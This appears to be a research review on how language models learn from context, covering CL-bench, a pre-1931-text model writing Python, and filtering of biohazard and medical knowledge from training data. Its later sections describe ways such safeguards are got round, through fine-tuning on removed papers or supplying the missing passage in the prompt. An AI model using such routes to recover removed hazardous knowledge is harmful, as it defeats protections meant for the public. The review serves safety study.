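The grader is a model, GPT-5.1, which agreed with two other AI judges more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of its gradings found it more than 90% accurate. That is good for most purposes, but all-or-nothing grading magnifies a judge's errors too. A judge that wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred would reject about 16% of perfect answers to tasks with 17 criteria. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following instructions, had three AI judges grade the same answers from 14 models. The average score was 68.1% with the most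 lenient judge and 61.2% with the strictest.

There is also no human score for comparison. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the material can't be fair test subjects, and that other people may lack the background to understand it. Without a human score, it's hard to know whether 24% reflects poor learning or a checklist that few careful professionals would complete.

### Scores since February

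Newer models have done somewhat better. In September 2026 the AllSpark Team reported 27.6% for Tencent's Hy4-preview, 27.0% for Kimi K3, 23.9% for Qwen3.8 and 20.9% for GLM-5.2. The team used the same judge but changed some brackets in the judge's instructions, so small differences from the February scores may not mean much. Tencent helped create the benchmark. Dou and colleagues note that they finished the data after Tencent released its HY 2.0 models, but that safeguard doesn't apply to Hy4-preview.

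The highest published score appears to be 28.1%, achieved by an older model, GPT-5.1. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites the method used, which raised the model's score by more than four points from February. The model writes out what the answer must satisfy, drafts an answer, then looks for faults and repairs them. GPT-5.1 could therefore fix some of its failures by reviewing its work, without new information about the subject. However, the method also gives the model sample grading criteria, which indicate the kind of thing the judge will check.

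Nobody seems to have published CL-bench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Results on two related tests suggest that these models would score well above 28%, though both tests depend less on unfamiliar knowledge than CL-bench does. On HANDBOOK.md, where a model must follow a 100-page company handbook while working in a simulated office, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.3%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of ordinary digital work that also has a strict pass rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 54.5% of tasks. Reasoning effort mattered more on *EverydayBench* than it had for GPT-5.1 on CL-bench. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at low effort and 45.5% at maximum.

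### Training on altered documents

Models might also improve if developers trained them on tasks like these. Paying experts to write the documents is expensive, and documents that models write tend to be simple and alike. Public documents are plentiful and varied, but they may already be in a model's training data. If the model answers a training question from memory, training on that answer doesn't teach it to learn from the document.

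The AllSpark Team slightly altered public documents so that models couldn't answer questions about them from memory. They collected 3,515 documents, including court opinions, company filings, game rulebooks and technical standards. GLM-5.2 then rewrote each one, changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and reordering lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without the document in its prompt. After GLM-5.2 rewrote the standard, the model scored almost zero without the document, because what it remembered no longer matched the text.

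Altering the documents also changed how the teacher model reasoned when it wrote the training answers. Its reasoning had a median length of about 4,000 tokens on altered documents and 2,600 on unaltered ones. In one example with an unaltered standard, the teacher drafted its answer from memory before referring to the first page. In another, with an altered standard, it worked through the text and cited sections as it went.

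GLM-5.2 wrote up to three questions about each document, with at least seven grading criteria per question. The teacher answered each question twice, with the document and without it, and a judge worked out the share of criteria that each answer met. The team kept a question only if it passed three conditions:

- with the document, the answer met at least 60% of the criteria;
- without it, the answer met no more than 30%;
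- the difference was at least 40 percentage points.

A question with shares of 80% and 20% would pass, but one with 65% and 28% would fail because the difference is only 37 points. About a third of the questions failed at first, and GLM-5.2 then rewrote them. The final collection had 9,625 examples, each with the teacher's full reasoning.

The team trained only one student model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the results don't show how the gains vary with model size. The team used supervised training first, then reinforcement learning with the share of criteria met as the reward.

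| Test | What it mainly measures | Before | After supervised training | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | Learning from documents | 13.7 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| CL-bench Life | The same with everyday material | 8.4 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 62.6 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| LongBench v2 | Understanding long documents | 58.1 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 57.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
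| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract puzzles | 47.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| OJBench | Competitive programming | 41.4 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

On CL-bench, the student matched its teacher, Qwen3.8, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. A thousand examples were enough for the student to reach 20.2%.

It is less clear what the student had learned. After supervised training, its score rose by 16 points on abstract puzzles, which have no document to read. Some of the improvement probably came from imitating the reasoning of a much stronger model. The teacher's thoroughness seems to have mattered especially. Kimi K3 scored higher on CL-bench than Qwen3.8 but reasoned about half as long, and a student trained on its answers reached only 19.7%. When the team penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, the score fell to 20.9%.

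One task shows how longer reasoning can help. The model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who is helping to install a doorbell and must gruffly decline personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Both students understood the installation guide, but the one taught by Kimi K3 reasoned briefly, said where to find the spare screw, and overlooked the rule about personal questions. The student taught by Qwen3.8 went through the rules one at a time and followed that rule.

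However, better instruction-following can't be the whole explanation. A student model taught by GLM-5.2 got worse on all five of the team's instruction-following tests, but its CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 19.8%.

It is also unclear how much the alterations themselves contributed, because the team didn't report training a student on unaltered versions of the same documents. They did test filtering the questions. With 3,000 examples each, a student trained on filtered questions scored 19.2% and one trained on unfiltered questions scored 17.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

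The student improved most on material it could not have memorised. On tasks the team classed as fictional or unclear, its score rose from 17.5% to 32.9%. On tasks based on public documents, altered or not, it rose from 9.0% to 14.1%. The team suggests that the public documents may come with harder tasks, which would also explain why the student did worse on them before training.

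## Writing Python with a model trained on text from before 1931

Models may have seen many of CL-bench's documents in training, and Kalamang text has been spreading online. One way to avoid this is to train a model only on text older than the subject of the test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie* and ask whether it can learn to program from a few examples.

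The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Its training data was 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute.

The first electronic computers date from the 1940s and Python from 1991, so a book from 1925 can't contain a Python program. This makes Python an unusually clean test of whether a model can learn a new skill from its context. Parts of it would still be familiar to a reader from 1930. Python borrows English words such as "return" and "if", and arithmetic, algebra and secret codes are much older than computers. Ada Lovelace set out a step-by-step calculation for a planned computing machine in 1843.

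### A hundred attempts at each problem

The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and describes in English what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result to check it. Levine and colleagues put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They measured pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts works.

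That is a generous way to score. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Even a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it about 10% of the time if given 100 attempts. A high pass@100 therefore shows that a model can write a correct program, but not that it can do so reliably.

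Levine and colleagues ran the test on pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web text, across a roughly thousandfold range of training compute. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained models at every scale, but they improved slowly and steadily as compute increased. The chart's vertical axis ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models seem to have solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

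The web-trained models had already seen code in training, while the old-text models had to get all their Python from the prompt, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how well each learns from a prompt. Levine and colleagues also don't report how the old-text models score without examples. Those scores would presumably be close to zero, but some HumanEval problems include working code in the question, which a model could copy.

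The upward trend is also hard to interpret. Every correct program from an old-text model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt. Larger models may be getting better at working out what a program does, or only at copying code without mistakes. Counting how many attempts ran without an error, whether or not they gave the right answer, would help to show which. Each HumanEval problem is worth only 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of three points would mean solving about five more problems. HumanEval also has a limited number of problems that one line can solve, and the trend so far doesn't show whether larger old-text models would write longer programs.

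### One changed sign

The team's best example is a problem about a simple cipher. The prompt includes a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. For each letter, the encoding function calculates

`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

`ord` turns a letter into a number, and `chr` does the reverse. Subtracting the number for "a" numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25. The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, which wraps letters near the end of the alphabet around to the beginning. talkie copied this line and changed the first plus sign to a minus sign. The table shows examples of both functions.

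| Step | Encoding "y" | Decoding "d" |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the alphabet, from 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Add 5 to encode, subtract 5 to decode | 29 | −2 |
| Remainder after dividing by 26 | 3 | 24 |
| Resulting letter | d | y |

The answer is correct, but it depends on how Python handles remainders of negative numbers, which the example doesn't show. In Python, the remainder of −2 divided by 26 is 24. In several other languages, including C and JavaScript, it is −2, and the same change of sign would turn the "d" into an underscore.

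Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, since the problem describes decoding in plain English, and a model that has learned about ciphers from old books could connect decoding with subtraction. But the model had 100 attempts, and a model that copies a line with occasional small changes would sometimes make the right change by chance. It would help to know how many attempts changed that sign and how many changed something else. If 40 attempts contained the right change and hardly any contained a wrong one, chance would be a poor explanation.

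### A weak reader with little to read

The prompt contained examples but no manual, so the model had to infer Python's rules. A manual might not have helped much, though. In the translation experiments, weaker models got more from examples than from explanations, and some used a complete grammar only as a dictionary.

talkie is also a weak model by current standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared it with other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. On the easier set, talkie scored 55.8%. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 50.8% with about an eighth as many parameters, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. Python tests on talkie therefore show what a fairly poor reader can learn from a few examples, and a stronger model with the same gap in its knowledge might learn much more.

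Part of the weakness comes from the many errors that software made when it read the training text from scanned pages. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy's name appears as "Dor(|tliy". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Scanning errors might do particular harm in programming, where a single misplaced bracket can stop a program from running, though nobody seems to have tested this. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

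The twin helps to show how much these problems matter, but it isn't a perfect comparison. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, though it did about as well on basic language and number tasks. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference. In the notes that accompany the code, the talkie-lm team warns that the two training collections also cover very different subjects.

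Modern wording may also lower the scores of models trained on old text. Luo and colleagues used a model to rewrite test questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in older prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's rose slightly, from 51.2% to 52.3%. HumanEval's instructions are written in modern programmers' English, so their style was unfamiliar to talkie, as was Python itself.

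A stronger model trained on old text would make a better test. In April 2026 the team was training one they expected to match GPT-3, and they hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The model planned for summer doesn't seem to have appeared by September, when *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

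### Leaks through the date filter

Levine and colleagues' results show that some text from after 1930 got into talkie's training data, although they call models like it "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. It could also give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

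Later text can enter an old collection when a library records the wrong date for a book or a later editor adds footnotes to an old one. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. The team built a classifier to look for words and phrases that didn't belong in the period, but it accepted or rejected whole documents, so a long book with one modern page could pass.

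While building TypewriterLM, a model meant to have no information from after 1913, Luo and colleagues found another way that later text can get into the training data. A catalogue may date every volume of a journal or other series to the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a Victorian one. They traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a volume misdated in this way.

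They also measured how much talkie knew about events before and after its cutoff. They described each event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Another model then graded the answers using either a strict standard, which required the right year and correct further information, or a looser one, which didn't require the year.

| | Events before the cutoff (719) | Events after it (1,025) |
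|---|---|---|
| Original model, strict | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Original model, loose | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Chat version, strict | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Chat version, loose | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The chat version's results are more informative, because the original model rarely answered correctly even about events its training text should have covered. The chat version's answers showed some knowledge of about nine of the later events and more than half of the earlier ones, so the leak was probably small. But the test used only one way of asking about each event, and talkie's answer about Roosevelt shows that other questions can reveal more knowledge.

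A leak of this size matters more for history than for Python. A single preface can reveal who won an election, but learning to program would normally take many examples. A misdated run of a scientific journal could contain some code, and larger models are better at learning from rare material. Leaked code could therefore explain part of the upward trend, though talkie's very simple programs suggest that little code leaked.

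### The French in GPT-2

Radford had run into a similar problem in 2019 as the lead author of the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, listed translation among the tasks the model could do without being trained for them. The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate a little between French and English, because they had deliberately removed non-English web pages from the training data.

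A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training data, or one part in 4,000. Much of it was on English pages that quoted a French phrase and explained it. For example, one page included the remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". The filter worked on whole pages, so it kept English pages with some French in them, just as talkie's filter could keep an old book with a modern preface.

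Without that search, GPT-2 would have appeared to translate a language it had never seen. Its French was poor, but the 10 megabytes of French in its training data were about twice the length of the Bible, and the quoted phrases often came with translations. A tiny share of a very large collection can be enough to teach a model the beginnings of a skill. This is also a concern when filtering out hazardous subjects.

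### Training on code, and newer tests

A model trained on old text can also learn to program through further training. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its modern twin on 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks, then tested both on 446 real bugs in software projects. talkie fixed 4.5% of them on average and the twin 5.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

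Both scores are very low, so the test could miss a real difference in ability. Still, fixing a fault in a real project usually takes more than changing one sign in an example. This suggests that talkie's trouble with Python came at least partly from lack of practice, and that pre-1931 English gave it a base to learn from. However, talkie learned through changes to its weights, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned the same things from a longer prompt.

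*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) directly compares learning from the prompt with learning from further training, using modern models and programming languages with almost no training data, including Gleam. Examples or relevant pages of documentation in the prompt helped with simple problems, but much less with hard ones. Fine-tuning the same models worked better, and further pretraining on whole code files and documentation seemed to work better still. Unlike talkie, these models could already program in other languages, but material about a new language in the prompt still helped them only to a limited extent.

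It is harder to be sure that a language is new to a modern model. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests FORM, a specialised language for long algebraic calculations. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for two of the three sets of problems, but GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% of the third. Anyone who had used only the first two sets might have concluded that the models had learned no FORM in training.

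A person learning a new programming language usually reads the manual, tries something, and looks at the error message. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes a system that lets a model work in much the same way, by browsing the table of contents, opening sections, searching the documentation by meaning, and running small programs to check its understanding. Searching by meaning matters because newcomers often don't know the language's name for the feature they need. In its test, talkie had no documentation and no chance to run a program and correct it.

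## Answering biology questions with the missing passage supplied

The gap in talkie's knowledge came from the age of its training text. Data filtering creates a similar gap on purpose, but a user may still put the missing text in the prompt.

### Tigers and zebras

A model can use information it didn't learn in training, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Their subject was unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model. Perfect unlearning would produce a model just like one that had never seen the removed material, so their argument also applies to models trained on filtered data.

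They imagine a model that knows six simple features and three animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped. A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops. Suppose the developer removes every trace of tigers. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. If a user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer recognise zebras.

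Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to check the requests that reach a model and the answers it gives. They expect such checks to be imperfect, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, and how widely its argument applies depends on how much knowledge is missing. One sentence is enough to restore the concept of a tiger because the model already has the concepts needed to define it. But models still made mistakes with the whole Kalamang grammar in the prompt. A removed branch of science could be like either case.

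### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of a filtered model that can read the missing text. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first released the paper in August 2025. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't monitor how people use these models or stop anyone from training them further.

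They removed biology related to biological weapons from the training data. Their filter and tests use proxy knowledge, their term for published science that is close to the dangerous subject but fairly harmless in itself.

The filter's first stage is a word list. A Llama model read about 15,000 papers on the subject, picked out technical terms, and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that are also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched the training data and flagged documents that contained two or more of these terms. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main collection passed.

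In the second stage, a small classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is about the subject. For example, a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs might contain two of the terms, but the classifier should let it through.

The word list is imprecise without the classifier. In one check it caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but more than half of those it flagged were about something else. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing.

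The researchers tried several combinations of the two stages. Their "strong" filter removes every document that the word list flags. The "weak" filter does the same for most of training and uses the classifier only in the final stage of training. The "extra-weak" filter uses the classifier throughout and removes a document only if the classifier gives it a more than 50% probability of belonging to the subject. All of these filters remove whole documents, unlike the method that Rathi and Radford prefer, which works on single tokens. Even the most computationally demanding filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

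### The same questions without a passage

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half more specialised text, mainly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice to reach the same total. Everything else was the same, so differences in the models' scores should come from the missing documents, apart from small random differences between training runs.

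The closed-book test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 questions with four options each. A model can do quite well on it without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly.

They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately as a continuation of the question, then picks the most probable answer. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on both versions.

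The scores in the table, all percentages, come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page. General ability is the average of four standard tests.

| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Extra weak | 0.94 | 2.02 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
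| Weak | 8.42 | 4.96 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong | 8.42 | 9.36 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| *Guessing* | | | *25* | *25* | |

The weak and strong filters removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version, and nearly all of it on the other version. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes the filtered models' scores as close to random chance, which is true only of the other version.

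The filtered models' remaining lead on multiple choice may come partly from good guessing. A question stayed in the test unless all three models had guessed it, so some easily guessed questions probably remain. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on papers that a Claude model had rewritten to be false. The models' scores often rose, even though these papers should have taught them no true biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language, which helped them use clues in the questions.

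The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about science. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both models' scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

The extra-weak filter removed less than 1% of the main collection but lowered the score on the second version by seven points. The other filters removed about nine times as many documents from the main collection and lowered the score by only another three to five points. Much of the knowledge was therefore in a few documents that were easy to recognise. The rest was harder to remove because it was in documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

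Filtering had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. The weakly filtered model's higher average across tests doesn't show that filtering improved it, because the difference comes almost entirely from one unstable test, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during the final stage of training.

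Even the unfiltered model was weak for its size. It answered 53% of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 72%. The researchers had stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% and used the rest of their budget on filtered versions. In a stronger model, removing the same documents might cause a larger drop.

### Resistance to further training

Someone with a copy of a filtered model can try to teach it the missing subject through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 24,453 papers from the collection on which the WMDP-Bio questions are based, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed clearly below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia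 articles restored none of the missing knowledge.

EleutherAI calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge isn't very much. They think good documents would be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that the WMDP tests and data cost more than $200,000 to make.

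Filtering seems to give this protection only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained without toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact.

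Two newer methods are meant to make a subject harder to relearn than filtering does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the knowledge to one part of a model during training and then deletes that part. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this slowed the relearning of biology more than strict filtering did, but only for the first 150 steps. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training on such papers as a model that was only filtered.

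Those results concern learning through weight updates. A model that relearns a subject slowly this way may still be able to answer questions about it when the prompt includes the relevant passage.

### A thousand questions about abstracts

To test this kind of reading, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the subject removed from training. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The answer had to be in the abstract, and the question had to make sense without mentioning the paper. They also told Claude which of the four options to make correct and asked it not to make that option the longest.

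Each model answered the questions without the abstract and then with it. According to EleutherAI's article, the filtered model scored close to random chance without the abstracts, but did much better with them and came close to the unfiltered model. The published chart shows bars without exact values, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection of models and data doesn't list the questions, so exact scores don't seem to be public.

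A model may need to know very little to answer these questions. Suppose an abstract about baking reports that a new yeast raised dough fastest at 31 degrees. Asked to choose the yeast's best temperature from 22, 27, 31 and 36 degrees, a model that knows nothing about yeast can answer correctly by picking the only option that appears in the abstract.

The real questions may be harder than this. Claude's instructions called for questions that needed "a deep understanding" and background knowledge even with the paper available. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of making them trivial for non-experts. No human seems to have tried the questions, so it's unclear how many a reader could answer just by matching words.

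Text about the right subject helped less when it didn't contain the answer. In a separate test on WMDP-Bio, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one when the prompt included 16 other questions with their answers.

The filtered model remained slightly behind the unfiltered one even with the abstracts. EleutherAI suggests that a model may do best when it can combine the text with what it already knows. That needn't mean the filtered model reads less well. Suppose both models find the answer in 80% of the abstracts, and the filtered model guesses the rest. Its score is

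80% + 0.25 × 20% = 85%

If the unfiltered model remembers enough biology to get 45% of the rest right, its score is

80% + 0.45 × 20% = 89%

The unfiltered model would then lead by four points although both read equally well. (These percentages are invented.)

The two tasks are very different, which helps explain why a single abstract helped so much when 300 million tokens of training had not closed the gap. The abstract only had to supply the answer to one question, and the model could refer to it while answering. After further training, the model had to answer hundreds of questions without the papers. A similar difference appeared in the experiment with invented words.

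### Finding an answer and learning a method

The open-book test measures the simplest use of a document, finding an answer that it states, and the models only had to choose among four options. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could learn a method from a document and apply it to a new problem, or combine what several documents say. CL-bench shows how much harder these tasks can be.

The result supports Shumailov and colleagues, but they claim more than it shows. A model that learns from the prompt what a tiger is should be able to draw new conclusions about tigers, whereas in the open-book test the passage already contained the conclusion. A better test of their argument would supply a chapter on a removed subject and ask questions whose answers follow from the chapter but don't appear in it.

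The models didn't have to find the passage. EleutherAI compares the test to a search tool that always returns the right text, with nothing misleading in it. Real search tools are less reliable, and models often failed to find the right Zhuang rule even when it was in the prompt.

The passages were short too. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on stretches of 2,048 tokens. The papers the abstracts came from average about 6,000 tokens, so most would not have fit. The study therefore can't show how well a filtered model would learn from a long document.

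The filtered models also still knew a good deal of ordinary biology, which probably helped them understand the abstracts. A commenter on the lead author's summary of the paper worried that a capable model could work out the removed knowledge from such general science, even without a document. The closed-book scores show little sign of this, but these models were small and answered without reasoning step by step.

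### Blocking the use of a passage

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. They train the model so that its internal processing breaks down when a chosen subject comes up. Filtered models with this safeguard were much worse at answering the questions, even with the abstract in the prompt, but no defence in the study withstood combined attacks.

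Circuit breaking can also damage other abilities. It lowered the strongly filtered model's score from 43.2% to 39.5% on MMLU and from 55.9% to 48.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A version with an additional kind of training avoided most of this damage, scoring 42.1% on MMLU and 56.2% on HellaSwag.

A model that can't learn about a subject from documents in its prompt is also of little use to a doctor or vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. Filtering alone preserves that use, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep control of their models could supply the relevant documents only to trusted users. They also expect a search tool to give malicious users little extra help, since they could read the same documents directly.

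Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since become less optimistic about filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worried in the fall of 2026 that the paper had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering and should have stressed that it is insufficient for open-weight models. O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable.

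*Deep Ignorance* can't test that prediction because all its models are the same size.

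## Removing medical text from models of increasing size

Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes on filtered and unfiltered text to find out whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Models that small have too little knowledge of dangerous subjects to test, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out medical text while trying to keep biology, the most closely related subject.

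The border between the two is partly a matter of choice. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine. They kept psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical genetics in the training data.

### Dropping documents or hiding tokens

The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine, so dropping them also removed a lot of non-medical text. It also left medical text behind, because about 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens. For example, one page about growing vegetables in water mentions a rise in foodborne illness.

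A token filter can hide that phrase and keep the text about vegetables. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford looked in one of Google's Gemma models for internal features that respond to medical ideas. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels and ran it over the whole collection.

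Suppose the classifier marks "her asthma eased" in the sentence "The rain stopped, her asthma eased, and she walked home." Loss masking leaves the phrase visible but doesn't train the model to predict it. The rest of the sentence still makes sense, but the model may learn something about asthma by using the phrase to predict what follows. Removal replaces the phrase with placeholders, so the model can't learn anything from the hidden words, but it trains on an incomplete sentence.

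To compare filtering tokens with filtering documents, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how much text the filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less.

### From loss to slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured damage by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. The medical test text came from research articles, and they calculated the loss only on its medical tokens.

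A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into training compute:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them.
2. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find the compute at which an unfiltered model would have that loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that amount. The result is the compute slowdown.

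The losses in this table are invented, and the compute is in arbitrary units.

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Compute for an unfiltered model to match | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.79 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.60 | 10 | 100 |

The filtered model in the last row has a loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches 3.60 with 10 units of compute, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100.

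The slowdown grows down the table because the filtered models improve more slowly. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, so the unfiltered loss is roughly a × C^(−α) and the filtered loss b × C^(−β), where β is smaller than α. Setting the two equal and solving for the unfiltered model's compute gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

where C is the filtered model's compute. In the table, β is half of α, so the slowdown grows with the square root of compute. As long as β stays below α, a larger model always has a larger slowdown, but the formula can't show whether that pattern continues beyond the sizes tested.

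Rathi and Radford's models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. In the largest model, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

They trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, and a 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. By this measure, the largest model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the largest trained with document filtering does about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

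The 7,000 is less secure than the 30. The smallest model in the series used about 1/900 of the largest one's compute, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of it would lie outside the range. Rathi and Radford must have extended their line or added a smaller model. (They trained one with 13 million parameters for another experiment.)

Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering. Training never rewarded these models for predicting medical words, so they may give these words a low probability even when they have learned something about what they mean. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem and also tested their largest models with questions.

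### Examinations and everyday questions

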